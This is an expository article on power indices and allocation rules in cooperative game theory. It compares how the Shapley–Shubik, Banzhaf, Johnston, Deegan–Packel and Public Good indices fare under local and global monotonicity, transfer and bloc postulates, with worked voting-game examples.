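# Monotonicity axioms for power indices and allocation rules

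## What do power indices and allocation rules measure?

A monotonicity axiom requires that a formula for distributing power or goods not give a participant less when that participant gains in some relevant respect. Such axioms apply to both power indices and allocation rules. A power index uses the rules of a vote to assign each voter a number that measures the voter's power. An allocation rule divides a sum of money, the seats of a parliament or a stock of goods among participants, based on what each contributes, claims or is entitled to. Economists, mathematicians and political scientists study both, largely with cooperative game theory, which concerns what groups can achieve by acting together. Several formulas in regular use violate at least one monotonicity axiom because of what they count.

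### Weight and power

Shareholders, disciplined parties and the member states of a council often cast blocs of votes of unequal size. The size of a player's bloc is its weight, which is a poor guide to its power. *Monotonicity of power in games with a priori unions* (Alonso-Meijide, Bowles and colleagues, 2008) opens with an example of three players who decide by simple majority. If the weights are 51, 44 and 5, player 1 can pass any motion alone, so the other two have no power despite holding 49 per cent of the votes. If the weights are 49, 44 and 7, no player can win alone but any two can win together, so all three have equal power. Player 2 has 44 votes in both cases, but it has no power in the first and a third of the power in the second.

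Politicians noticed long before game theorists did that voting power can differ from voting weight. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace this observation to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, who feared that the large American states would have more power in the House of Representatives than their numbers of seats suggested. By modern measures, though, power among those 13 blocs of seats would have been almost proportional to weight. Nassau County, New York, is a clearer example. In 1964 the six members of its Board of Supervisors held 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58. Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion, and no motion could pass without two of them. The member with 21 votes therefore had no influence, and neither did the members with 2.

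The lawyer John Banzhaf took such cases to court. His *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf, 1968) reports that in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, New York's highest court accepted that a weighted voting plan could look proportional to population and still leave small towns unable to affect any decision. The court required the county boards to produce computer analyses of their plans.

### Games, coalitions and swings

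The standard model, called a simple game, represents a voting rule by the groups that can win. It has a set N of n players and a function v that assigns 1 to each winning coalition (a group of players able to pass a motion) and 0 to each losing one. The empty coalition loses, the coalition of all players wins, and adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one.

A weighted voting game is a simple game that can be written as [q; w1, ..., wn], where a coalition wins if its members' weights sum to at least the quota q. The two majority games above are [51; 51, 44, 5] and [51; 49, 44, 7]. Some rules that are not stated in terms of weights can also be written this way. For example, Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, writes the UN Security Council's rule, ignoring abstentions, with a quota of 39, a weight of 7 for each of the five permanent members and a weight of 1 for each of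 the ten others. The American federal legislative system, with its two chambers and the president, cannot be written as a weighted voting game.

Many sets of weights can represent the same game. Kurz (2014), in *The inverse problem for power distributions in committees*, gives the examples [2; 2, 1, 1] and [3; 3, 2, 1]. In both, player 1 wins alone and players 2 and 3 win together. An index that depends only on which coalitions win must therefore give each player the same power in both versions, even though players 2 and 3 have equal weights in the first and weights of 2 and 1 in the second.

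Three further notions do most of the work:

- A minimal winning coalition is a winning coalition that loses if any one of its members leaves.
- A swing for player i is a losing coalition S, without i, that becomes winning when i joins. Player i is then critical in the enlarged coalition.
- A dummy, or null player, has no swings. Equivalently, a dummy belongs to no minimal winning coalition.

A player has a swing if and only if it belongs to some minimal winning coalition. Every member of a minimal winning coalition is critical in it, and so has a swing. Conversely, if adding player i turns a losing coalition S into a winning one, we can remove members from the winning coalition until it is minimal. The resulting coalition still contains i, because every coalition inside S loses.

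### Six indices

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the first index to become widely known, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They wanted to detect, before any vote took place, biases in a voting system that its designers had neither intended nor suspected. Imagine that the players join a coalition one at a time in random order, with every order equally likely. The player whose arrival makes the coalition winning is pivotal, and the Shapley–Shubik index is the probability of being pivotal. If s is the number of players in S, then s! orders are possible for the players who come before i and (n − s − 1)! for those who come after, so

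Shapley–Shubik index of i = the sum, over all swings S for i, of s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

The second approach ignores order. The absolute Banzhaf index counts the swings for player i, written η(i), and divides by the number of coalitions that i could join:

Absolute Banzhaf index of i = η(i) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The absolute Banzhaf index of player i equals the probability that i's vote decides the outcome when every other player votes yes or no by tossing a fair coin. Banzhaf reached the idea in the 1960s without knowing that Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist, had published it in 1946. Napel shows, as Penrose also knew, that under this model the probability that the outcome matches i's vote is one half plus half the index. A dummy, whose index is zero, is therefore on the winning side half the time.

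Banzhaf's followers introduced the normalised Banzhaf index, which rescales the swing counts so that they sum to 1:

Normalised Banzhaf index of i = η(i) / (η(1) + ... + η(n))

The political geographer R. J. Johnston altered the count in 1978. Where Banzhaf gives a full point to each critical player in a winning coalition, Johnston splits a single point equally among them. Let c(T) be the number of critical players in a winning coalition T, and let k be the number of winning coalitions that have at least one critical player. Then

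Johnston index of i = (1/k) × the sum of 1/c(T) over all T in which i is critical

The last two indices look only at minimal winning coalitions. Let m be their number, m(i) the number that contain player i, and t the number of players in T. John Deegan and Edward Packel, also in 1978, split a point equally among the members of each:

Deegan–Packel index of i = (1/m) × the sum of 1/t over all minimal winning T that contain i

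Manfred Holler's Public Good Index of 1982, also called the Holler–Packel index, gives every member the whole point and rescales at the end:

Public Good Index of i = m(i) / (m(1) + ... + m(n))

*The Cost of Getting Local Monotonicity* (Freixas and Kurz, 2014) shows that Johnston's index is the equal-division version of Banzhaf's, and that the Deegan–Packel index is the equal-division version of Holler's. Holler does not divide the point among a coalition's members because some benefits are public goods, which one member can enjoy without leaving less for the others. Both Holler's index and the Deegan–Packel index ignore coalitions that are not minimal, meaning those with at least one member they do not need. In *Local Monotonicity of Power*, Holler and Napel (2003) accept that such coalitions form, but attribute them to luck, tradition or similar preferences and so do not treat their formation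 as evidence of power.

### One game under all six

Holler and Napel use the game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] to show how much the choice of index can matter. Thirteen of its 32 coalitions win. In the table, x and y stand for any two different players among 3, 4 and 5, who each hold 15 votes.

| Winning coalition | Number of this form | Critical players |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| {1, 2, x} | 3 | 1 and 2 |
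| {1, x, y} | 3 | 1, x and y |
| {1, 2, x, y} | 3 | 1 |
| {1, 3, 4, 5} | 1 | 1 |
| {2, 3, 4, 5} | 1 | 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | 1 | nobody |

The minimal winning coalitions are those in which every member is critical: {1,2}, {1,3,4}, {1,3,5}, {1,4,5} and {2,3,4,5}.

The Banzhaf counts come from the last column. Player 1 is critical in 11 coalitions, player 2 in 5 and each small player in 3. Dividing these counts by 2⁴ = 16 gives the absolute index, and dividing them by their total, 25, gives the normalised index.

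In the Shapley–Shubik index, the weight of a swing depends on the size of the losing coalition. With five players, a swing of size 1 or 3 has weight 1/20 and a swing of size 2 has weight 1/30. Player 1 has one swing of size 1, six of size 2 and four of size 3, so its index is 1/20 + 6/30 + 4/20 = 27/60. Player 2 gets 1/20 + 3/30 + 1/20 = 12/60, and each small player gets 2/30 + 1/20 = 7/60.

Johnston's index assigns one point to each winning coalition that has a critical player and splits it equally among that coalition's critical players. Player 1 gets a whole point four times, shares a point with one other player four times, and shares with two others three times, for a total of 7. Player 2 gets 9/4 and each small player gets 11/12. The points sum to 12, so dividing each total by 12 gives the index.

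For the Deegan–Packel index, player 1 receives 1/2 from {1,2} and 1/3 from each of three other coalitions, player 2 receives 1/2 + 1/4, and each small player receives 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/4. Dividing these totals by 5, the number of minimal winning coalitions, gives the index. The Public Good Index counts only memberships in these coalitions: 4 for player 1, 2 for player 2 and 3 for each small player, out of a total of 15.

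| Index | Player 1 (weight 35) | Player 2 (weight 20) | Each of players 3, 4, 5 (weight 15) | Sum over all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 27/60 = 0.450 | 12/60 = 0.200 | 7/60 = 0.117 | 1 |
| Absolute Banzhaf | 11/16 = 0.688 | 5/16 = 0.313 | 3/16 = 0.188 | 25/16 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 11/25 = 0.440 | 5/25 = 0.200 | 3/25 = 0.120 | 1 |
| Johnston | 84/144 = 0.583 | 27/144 = 0.188 | 11/144 = 0.076 | 1 |
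| Deegan–Packel | 18/60 = 0.300 | 9/60 = 0.150 | 11/60 = 0.183 | 1 |
| Public Good | 4/15 = 0.267 | 2/15 = 0.133 | 3/15 = 0.200 | 1 |

The first four rows rank the players by weight, but the last two put player 2, with 20 votes, below players with 15. Player 2 can win with player 1 alone, so only one minimal winning coalition contains them both. A small player who joins player 1 needs a second small player and has two to choose from, so each small player is in two minimal winning coalitions with player 1. Player 2 is also critical in {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and {1,2,5}, but these coalitions would win without the small player, so neither Holler's count nor Deegan and Packel's includes them. Specialists disagree about whether the reversed ranking is a defect of the two indices or reveals something about the game.

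### From votes to money

The Shapley–Shubik index is a special case of an older allocation rule. In a transferable-utility game, v(S) is the amount that coalition S could earn alone, in money or something else its members can split freely, and it can be any number. The marginal contribution of player i to S is v(S with i) − v(S), the amount i adds to the coalition's worth by joining. In a simple game, this is 1 at a swing and 0 otherwise.

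The Shapley value pays each player the average of these contributions, with the same weights as before:

Shapley value of i = the sum, over all S without i, of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, applies the Shapley value to a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own only their labour. Suppose there are two peasants, and the crop is worth 6 with one worker and 9 with two. The landlord does not work, so a crop requires both the landlord and at least one peasant. If the three arrive in random order, the landlord is equally likely to be first, second or third, and contributes 0, 6 or 9 respectively. The landlord's value is therefore 5, and the peasants, who are interchangeable, get 2 each. A competitive labour market would pay each peasant the product of the last worker, which is 3, and leave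 the landlord 3. With a differently shaped production curve, the landlord can get more from the competitive market than from the Shapley value.

That calculation illustrates two properties. Efficiency means that the shares add up to exactly the amount available, v(N), which is 9 here and 1 in a simple game. Anonymity, also called symmetry, means that relabelling the players relabels their shares and changes nothing else, which is why the two peasants receive the same share. Shapley proved that his value is the only rule with these properties that is also additive, meaning that a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of the player's shares in each. His version of efficiency also guarantees that a player who never contributes anything gets nothing. The proof does not directly apply to voting, because the sum of two simple games gives some coalitions a worth of 2 and so is not a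 simple game. Felsenthal and Machover fault Shapley and Shubik for telling political scientists that any other index would be logically inconsistent.

Another of Shapley's examples is both a market game and a voting game. One trader has a left glove, two others have a right glove each, and a matched pair is worth a dollar. A coalition earns the dollar if it contains the left glove and at least one right glove. The voting game [3; 2, 1, 1] has the same winning coalitions. The Shapley value gives the owner of the left glove 2/3 of the dollar and each of the others 1/6, and the Shapley–Shubik index gives the voters the same numbers.

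### A share of a prize or a chance to decide

Any index whose values are non-negative and sum to 1 can serve as a rule for dividing a prize of 1. Freixas and Pons (2019), in *A probabilistic unified approach for power indices in simple games*, go further and derive four of the six indices as expected winnings. One winning coalition forms, its critical members split the prize equally, and everybody else gets nothing. The indices then differ only in the chances they give to the coalitions:

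| Index | Coalitions that can form | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Johnston | winning, with at least one critical member | equal |
| Normalised Banzhaf | winning, with at least one critical member | proportional to the number of critical members |
| Deegan–Packel | minimal winning | equal |
| Public Good | minimal winning | proportional to the number of members |

The derivation is correct, but that does not make every story about how coalitions form plausible. To get the Public Good values in the five-player game, {2,3,4,5} must be twice as likely to form as {1,2}, though four parties usually find it harder to agree than two. Freixas and Pons also construct a model in which small coalitions are more likely. In 1980, the philosopher Brian Barry had already objected that the normalised Banzhaf index weights each coalition by the number of members who could bring it down. That weighting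 appears in the table as an assumption.

The values of the absolute Banzhaf index cannot be read as shares of a prize, since in the five-player game they sum to 25/16. Felsenthal and Machover think it is a mistake to look for such a reading. They distinguish I-power, a voter's potential influence over whether a motion passes, from P-power, a voter's expected share of a fixed prize. Penrose and Banzhaf wanted to measure I-power, while Shapley and Shubik wanted to measure P-power. Felsenthal and Machover consider I-power the more natural notion because most votes concern a law or resolution that affects winners and losers alike, with no prize to divide. They also judge the Johnston index and the Public Good Index to be incoherent hybrids of the two notions.

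The distinction is still in use. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) calculates both main indices for an enlarged Council of the EU, treating the Banzhaf index as a measure of influence and the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of shares. The distinction is not clear-cut, however, because the Shapley–Shubik index also measures influence if all voters have the same probability of voting yes, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, instead of each voting yes independently with probability one half.

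When voting rules change, a voter's chance of deciding the outcome can rise while its share of total power falls. In [3; 1, 1, 1, 0] the fourth voter is a dummy and the other three must agree; Felsenthal and Machover compare it with [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], where any three of the four suffice. The first voter's swings rise from 2 to 3, so its absolute Banzhaf index rises from 1/4 to 3/8. Its normalised index falls from 1/3 to 1/4 because the fourth voter now has swings too, and the total grows faster than the first voter's count. Pradeep Dubey and Shapley warned in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979) that this normalisation is "not as innocent as it seems". A monotonicity axiom may therefore test the rescaling as much as the underlying swing count.

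## What do local and global monotonicity require?

A monotonicity axiom for voting can compare two players under one rule, or the same player under two rules. Turnovec's *Monotonicity of Power Indices* (1997) named these local and global monotonicity, respectively. Other authors have stated closely related axioms about players who can replace one another, players who give votes away and players who merge.

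The game [8; 5, 4, 3, 2] can illustrate most of the definitions. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) uses it as an example. Its minimal winning coalitions are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3,4}.

### Two players in one game

Local monotonicity is the requirement that, within one weighted voting game, a player with at least as much weight as another has at least as much power:

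If wi ≥ wj in [q; w1, ..., wn], then the power of i ≥ the power of j.

The economist Michael Allingham proposed an axiom of this kind in 1975. Deegan and Packel's index violates it, and they called such a violation the paradox of weighted voting.

The axiom allows a heavier player to have the same power as a lighter one, and it could not require strictly more. In the example, players 2 and 3 have 4 and 3 votes, but each can win with only player 1's support, and without player 1 each needs both of the others. An index that depends only on which coalitions win therefore has no basis for distinguishing them.

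Not every simple game has weights, so a more general axiom needs another way to compare players. Player i dominates player j if, for every coalition S containing neither of them, S with i wins whenever S with j wins. The domination is strict if j does not also dominate i. Holler and Napel, in *Monotonicity of Power and Power Measures*, credit John Isbell with introducing the relation in 1958 under the name desirability. In the example, player 3 strictly dominates player 4, because {1,3} has the 8 votes needed to win and {1,4} has only 7. A player with a veto dominates every other player, since no coalition can win without that player.

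Some pairs of players are not comparable in this way. Suppose that the minimal winning coalitions are {1,2} and {3,4}. Player 1 can turn {2} into a winning coalition and player 3 cannot, while the reverse is true for {4}, so neither player dominates the other.

The dominance postulate requires that i have at least as much power as j whenever i dominates j. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover proposed it in *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power* (1995). The postulate implies local monotonicity. Suppose wi ≥ wj, and take any coalition S that contains neither player. If S with j reaches the quota, then S with i reaches it too, because i brings at least as many votes. So i dominates j and, by the postulate, has at least as much power.

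The reverse implication also holds for weighted games. Suppose that i dominates j. If i is at least as heavy as j, then i has at least as much power by local monotonicity. If i is lighter, then j also dominates i, so the two are interchangeable and swapping their weights leaves the set of winning coalitions unchanged. For example, [8; 5, 4, 3, 2] and [8; 5, 3, 4, 2] are the same game. By local monotonicity, the first description implies that player 2 has at least as much power as player 3, and the second implies the reverse, so their power is equal.

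Local monotonicity ranks players by weight and also requires interchangeable players to have equal power, even when their weights differ. For weighted games, the dominance postulate adds no further requirement unless it also demands strict inequalities.

Some authors apply the local axiom only when wi > wj. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues show that this version is equivalent to the one that also covers players of equal weight. This is again because one game has many sets of weights. If i and j have equal weights, we can raise i's weight by an amount too small to bring any losing coalition up to the quota. The game doesn't change, but i is now heavier, so i must have at least as much power as j. Raising j's weight instead shows that j has at least as much power as i, so the two have equal power.

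The variety of weights also means that the weights themselves cannot serve as the index. They would trivially satisfy every axiom in this section, but they could give a player different amounts of power in two descriptions of the same game.

### One player in two games

Global monotonicity applies to any two games with the same players, quota and total weight. If player i has at least as much weight in the first game as in the second, and no other player has more weight in the first than in the second, then i must have at least as much power in the first.

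One might expect this because the total weight is fixed, so i gains exactly as much as all the others lose together. A coalition containing i receives the whole of i's gain and bears at most all of the others' losses, so its weight does not fall. A coalition without i gains no weight. Therefore, if S was losing without i and winning with i before the change, both are still true afterwards. Player i keeps every swing it had and may acquire new ones. Dall'Aglio, Fragnelli and Moretti (2018) credit this lemma to Turnovec in *Indices of criticality in simple games*.

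For example, suppose player 1 takes one vote each from players 2 and 4, which changes [8; 5, 4, 3, 2] to [8; 7, 3, 3, 1]. Player 1 keeps its five swings, at {2}, {3}, {2,3}, {2,4} and {3,4}, and gains two more, at {4} and {2,3,4}. An index that adds up a fixed positive amount for each swing must therefore be globally monotonic, but an index that then divides this sum by the total for all players need not be, because that total can change too.

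Each condition in the definition is needed. If other players' weights could rise, the axiom would rule out results that are obviously right. In [51; 51, 44, 5], player 2 has no power. In [51; 49, 43, 8], it has one vote fewer but a third of the power, because player 1 has lost its majority. Global monotonicity does not apply because, going from the second game to the first, player 2 gains a vote but player 1 gains two.

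The condition on the total prevents a different problem. With a quota of 5, suppose the weights change from (3, 2) to (4, 0). Player 1 gains a vote and player 2 gains none, but the total falls from 5 to 4, so no coalition can win. Before the change, the two players could pass motions together and player 1 had a veto. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues avoid the problem by defining weights as shares that sum to 1, while Dall'Aglio and colleagues state the condition separately.

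The argument about swings requires only that the total weight does not fall as i gains weight, so it would also support a broader axiom that covers a player who gains new votes at nobody's expense. Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz, in *I-Power and P-Power*, examine this change in reverse. The largest member of a committee with the rule [9; 6, 4, 1, 1, 1] permanently stops using one of its 6 votes, and the quota stays at 9. Its swings fall from 9 to 8, and its absolute Banzhaf index from 9/16 to 8/16. But the three smallest members lose all their swings, so the largest member's normalised Banzhaf index rises from 9/19 to 1/2. Turnovec's axiom does not cover this case, because the total weight falls from 13 to 12.

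### From global to local

Turnovec also proved that a globally monotonic index is locally monotonic if it treats players symmetrically. The proof compares a game with a copy in which two players have swapped weights.

Suppose player i is heavier than player j in a game v, and let v′ be the same game with their weights swapped. Going from v′ to v, i gains weight, j loses the same amount and nothing else changes. By global monotonicity, i has at least as much power in v as in v′. But v′ is v with the labels i and j exchanged, so by anonymity i's power in v′ equals j's power in v. So i has at least as much power as j in v. If i and j have equal weights, exchanging their labels leaves the game unchanged, and their power is equal by anonymity alone.

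In the running example, swapping the votes of players 1 and 4 gives the game [8; 2, 4, 3, 5], in which player 1 is in player 4's old position. Player 1 cannot have less power with 5 votes than with 2, so it cannot have less power than player 4 in the original game.

The swap uses only anonymity and global monotonicity, so the argument holds however the index is calculated. Dall'Aglio and colleagues define indices that also credit players who would become critical only after others had left a coalition. They prove that their combined indices are anonymous and globally monotonic. Turnovec's implication therefore extends to these indices, although they leave that question open.

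Without anonymity, global monotonicity does not imply local monotonicity. An index that assigns all the power to player 1, whatever the weights, is globally monotonic because the assignment never changes. But it violates local monotonicity whenever another player has more weight than player 1.

Local monotonicity does not imply global monotonicity, even for anonymous indices. The local axiom restricts how players rank within each game, but not how their shares compare across games. For example, an artificial index could equal the Shapley–Shubik index except in games with a dictator, a player who decides alone, where it gives everyone an equal share. This index is locally monotonic because it never ranks a lighter player above a heavier one. In [51; 50, 30, 20] it gives player 1 a share of 2/3. If player 2 gives player 1 one vote, the game becomes [51; 51, 29, 20], player 1 becomes a dictator,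 and its share drops to 1/3. The normalised Banzhaf index, which is used in practice, is also locally but not globally monotonic, as Alonso-Meijide and colleagues point out.

### Giving votes away

Felsenthal and Machover considered a simpler change of weights, in which one player gives some of its votes to one other player. Their transfer postulate requires that the donor not gain power, and they call a violation the donation paradox. Earlier writers had called any redistribution a paradox if a player lost weight and gained power. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, endorse the narrower definition because when several transfers happen at once, a donor may benefit from a transfer between other players.

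The weak form of the postulate for the donor is equivalent to the weak form for the recipient. If j gives votes to i, i could restore the original game by giving them back. The postulate implies that i would not gain from returning them, so i did not lose by receiving them.

In this weak form, the transfer postulate is equivalent to global monotonicity. Global monotonicity implies the postulate because undoing a gift of votes from i to j raises i's weight, lowers j's and leaves the total unchanged, so i had at least as much power before the gift as after it. For the converse, suppose that i gains weight and each of the other players loses some or none. Start from the game after this change and let i give back the lost weight, one player at a time. Each step is a donation by i to a single player, so i's power does not rise. The last step restores the original game, so i has at least as much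 power after its gain as before it.

We can apply this to the change from [8; 5, 4, 3, 2] to [8; 7, 3, 3, 1]. Starting from the second game, player 1 returns one vote to player 2, which gives [8; 6, 4, 3, 1], and then one to player 4, which restores the first game. Player 1's absolute Banzhaf index falls from 7/8 to 5/8 after the first transfer and stays there after the second. The fixed total matters here too, because it ensures that the coalition of all players can still win at every stage.

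For games without weights, Abizadeh and Vetta define a donation by its effect on the winning coalitions. If j gives its whole vote to i, a coalition containing i wins exactly when it would have won before with both players, and a coalition without i wins exactly when it would have won before with neither. Player j therefore becomes a dummy. A partial donation produces a game between the original and this one, so no coalition that contains i but not j goes from winning to losing, and none that contains j but not i goes from losing to winning.

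### Mergers

When one player absorbs another's votes, the bloc postulate requires the resulting bloc to have at least as much power as the absorbing player had before. Either player can be treated as the absorbing one, so the bloc must have at least as much power as its more powerful member had.

In 1975, the political scientist Steven Brams called it a paradox when a bloc has less power than its two members had in total. Felsenthal and Machover rejected that standard, and the unanimity game [3; 1, 1, 1] shows why. Each player has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. If two of them merge, the game becomes [3; 2, 1], and the bloc has 1/2. That is less than the members' total of 2/3, but it is not a paradox, because the third player has a veto both before and after the merger. The bloc postulate is satisfied because 1/2 is more than the 1/3 that each member had alone.

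The transfer postulate implies the bloc postulate. If j gives all its votes to i, then i does not lose power under the transfer postulate, and j becomes a dummy. Laruelle and Valenciano model a merger this way, leaving j's seat in place without any influence. Abizadeh and Vetta remove the seat, so they must also assume that removing a dummy does not change anyone else's power. They include this assumption, along with anonymity, in their definition of a measure of voting power.

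Felsenthal and Machover showed in a 1998 book that the transfer postulate implies both the bloc postulate and the dominance postulate, as Abizadeh and Vetta report. For weighted games, the weak form of the dominance result follows from the steps above. In these games, the transfer postulate is equivalent to global monotonicity, global monotonicity and anonymity together imply local monotonicity, and local monotonicity is equivalent to weak dominance.

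A result of Laruelle and Valenciano seems at first to contradict this. They measure power as the probability that a voter is decisive, and allow any pattern of voting behaviour, including those in which some voters tend to vote alike. Whatever the pattern, their measure satisfies the transfer and bloc postulates, but it can violate dominance. In one of their examples, three small left-wing parties and a larger right-wing party vote under the rule [3; 1, 1, 1, 2]. Half the time only the left-wing parties vote yes, and half the time only the right-wing party does. In the first case the motion passes with exactly 3 votes, so any small party could have stopped it by voting no. In the second case the motion fails with 2 votes, and any small party could have made it pass by voting yes. Each small party is therefore always decisive and the large party never is, even though it strictly dominates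 each of them.

The theorem still holds because this measure is not anonymous. A party's power depends on its identity as well as its position in the rule, even when the pattern of voting is held fixed. Laruelle and Valenciano conclude that the transfer and bloc postulates are sound but weak, since very different measures satisfy them.

### Strict and weak versions

Authors use the same names for requirements of different strength. According to Abizadeh and Vetta, Felsenthal and Machover's dominance postulate requires a strictly dominant player to have strictly more power than the player it dominates. Laruelle and Valenciano require only that the dominant player not have less. Abizadeh and Vetta require strictly more, and also require that players who dominate each other have equal power. An index that gave every player 1/n in every game would satisfy Laruelle and Valenciano's version but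 violate the other two.

For transfers, Felsenthal and Machover use a strict inequality but exclude dummies, whereas Abizadeh and Vetta use a weak inequality. No strict version can apply to every gift of votes, because some gifts do not affect the game. In the running example, if player 4 gives player 1 a vote, the new game [8; 6, 4, 3, 1] has the same winning coalitions as before. Versions of the bloc postulate also differ. Holler and Napel require a strict gain whenever the absorbed player is not a dummy, while Abizadeh and Vetta do not require a strict gain.

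The table uses the weak version of every axiom. The first five rows concern weighted games, and those that involve the global axiom or a transfer have a fixed quota and total weight.

| If an index satisfies | does it satisfy | Further condition or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| dominance | local monotonicity? | yes |
| local monotonicity | dominance? | yes |
| global monotonicity | local monotonicity? | yes, if the index is anonymous |
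| global monotonicity | the transfer postulate? | yes, and the reverse also holds |
| local monotonicity | global monotonicity? | no: normalised Banzhaf index |
| the transfer postulate | dominance? | yes, if the index is anonymous |
| the transfer postulate | the bloc postulate? | yes, if removing a dummy changes nobody else's power |
| dominance | the bloc postulate? | no: normalised Banzhaf index |

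## Which power indices satisfy which criteria?

Of the six indices, only Shapley–Shubik and absolute Banzhaf satisfy all the criteria defined above. The normalised Banzhaf and Johnston indices never rank a lighter player above a heavier one, but under either of them a player can lose power by gaining votes. The Deegan–Packel index and the Public Good Index satisfy none of the criteria.

The table also covers two newer proposals. Dan Felsenthal's 2016 index counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members, and Abizadeh and Vetta's Recursive Measure gives partial credit to voters who are not critical. All entries refer to the weak versions of the criteria.

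| Index | Local monotonicity and dominance | Global monotonicity and transfer | Bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | yes | yes | yes |
| Absolute Banzhaf | yes | yes | yes |
| Recursive Measure | yes | yes | yes |
| Felsenthal (2016) | yes | yes | yes |
| Normalised Banzhaf | yes | no | no |
| Johnston | yes | no | no |
| Deegan–Packel | no | no | no |
| Public Good | no | no | no |

Felsenthal and Machover worked out in 1995 which criteria the Shapley–Shubik, normalised Banzhaf, Johnston and Deegan–Packel indices satisfy. Holler and Napel report the same results for the three of these indices they cover, and add results for absolute Banzhaf and the Public Good Index.

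Turnovec's 1997 paper proves that the "Banzhaf–Coleman" index, meaning the normalised Banzhaf index, is locally but not globally monotonic. This does not contradict the second row, which covers the absolute Banzhaf index. That index is globally monotonic.

### Indices that weight swings

The Shapley–Shubik and absolute Banzhaf indices have the same form:

Index of i = the sum, over all swings S for i, of p(s)

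Here s is the number of players in S, and p(s) is a non-negative weight that depends only on s and the number of players in the game. The absolute Banzhaf index gives every swing the same weight, while the weights in the Shapley–Shubik index vary with s.

Every index of this form satisfies global monotonicity and the equivalent transfer postulate, because a player who gains weight at the others' expense keeps all its swings, and a player who gives votes away cannot gain any.

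The formula also ignores the players' names, so local monotonicity follows by Turnovec's argument about swapped weights.

A direct proof of dominance covers games without weights as well. Suppose i dominates j, and j is critical in a winning coalition T.

- If T contains i, then i is critical in T too. T loses without j, and removing i instead leaves j in i's place, which cannot be an improvement.
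- If T does not contain i, put i in j's place. The new coalition wins because i dominates j, and i is critical in it because the other members lose on their own.

This matches each coalition in which j is critical with a different coalition of the same size in which i is critical, so player i has at least as many swings of every size as j.

The proof needs weights that do not depend on who is in the coalition. Holler and Napel cite work by Matthew Braham and Frank Steffen, who assumed that some groups of voters tend to vote alike. A heavier player is still critical in at least as many coalitions as a lighter one, but those coalitions may be less likely to form, so the index can violate local monotonicity.

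For the bloc postulate, we also need to know that removing a dummy doesn't change anyone else's power. Shapley–Shubik meets this condition because a dummy's arrival never affects who is pivotal in a random order. Absolute Banzhaf does too because adding a dummy doubles both the number of swings for every other player and the divisor.

Under the absolute Banzhaf index, the power of a bloc of two players, i and j, is exactly the sum of its members' power. Let S be a coalition of the other players that loses alone and wins with both i and j. If S wins with i alone but not with j alone, then i has two swings, one by joining S and one by joining S with j, and j has none. If S wins with either player alone, each has one swing, by joining S. If S needs both, each has one swing, by joining S with the other player. In every case the two players have two swings in total and the bloc has one, but the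 bloc's divisor is half as large because the game has one fewer player, so the bloc's power equals the sum.

### What rescaling does

Dividing by the total number of swings affects comparisons between games but not the ranking of players within a game, so the normalised Banzhaf index still satisfies dominance.

In the game [8; 4, 4, 1, 1, 1], no motion can pass without both large players, and the three small players are dummies. If player 2 gives player 1 one vote, the game becomes [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1]. Players 1 and 2 can still win together, but player 1 can also win with the three small players. Player 1 is better off because it keeps its veto and no longer depends on player 2.

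Player 1's swings rise from 8 to 9, player 2's fall from 8 to 7, and each small player's rise from 0 to 1. The total rises from 16 to 19, so player 1's share falls from 1/2 to 9/19.

| Index | Player 1 in [8; 4, 4, 1, 1, 1] | Player 1 in [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Banzhaf | 8/16 = 0.500 | 9/16 = 0.563 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 1/2 = 0.500 | 11/20 = 0.550 |
| Johnston | 1/2 = 0.500 | 19/36 = 0.528 |
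| Normalised Banzhaf | 1/2 = 0.500 | 9/19 = 0.474 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1/2 = 0.500 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| Public Good | 1/2 = 0.500 | 1/3 = 0.333 |

The Shapley–Shubik values also sum to 1, but they need no rescaling, because they are the players' probabilities of being pivotal and exactly one player is pivotal in each order.

Player 1's Deegan–Packel and Public Good values fall the most. Before the gift, the only minimal winning coalition is {1,2}, where player 1 is one of two members. The gift adds a second, {1,3,4,5}, where player 1 is one of four.

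A merger can have the same effect as a gift. In [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], player 1 has 33 of the 69 swings, or 0.478. If it absorbs one of the small players, the game becomes [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1], and its share falls to 17 of 36 swings, or 0.472, although its absolute index rises from 33/64 to 34/64.

Machover's *Notions of A Priori Voting Power* treats absolute influence as primary and relative influence as derived from it by rescaling. Rescaling discards the absolute level of influence. In a committee of seven equal voters, each voter has an absolute Banzhaf index of 20/64 under simple majority and only 1/64 under unanimity, but the normalised index is 1/7 in both cases.

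### Johnston's smaller failures

The same exchange of i for j proves that Johnston's index satisfies dominance. When i replaces j in a coalition, any other member who is critical afterwards was critical before. Player i therefore splits the point with no more members than j did.

The Johnston index rises in the table above, but Felsenthal and Machover showed that it suffers from the donation and bloc paradoxes. We can construct a donation paradox from the game [18; 6, 6, 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. All three large players must agree, the small players are dummies, and each large player has a Johnston index of 1/3. If player 2 gives player 1 one vote, the game becomes [18; 7, 5, 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. Players 1 and 3 can now win without player 2 if all five small players join them.

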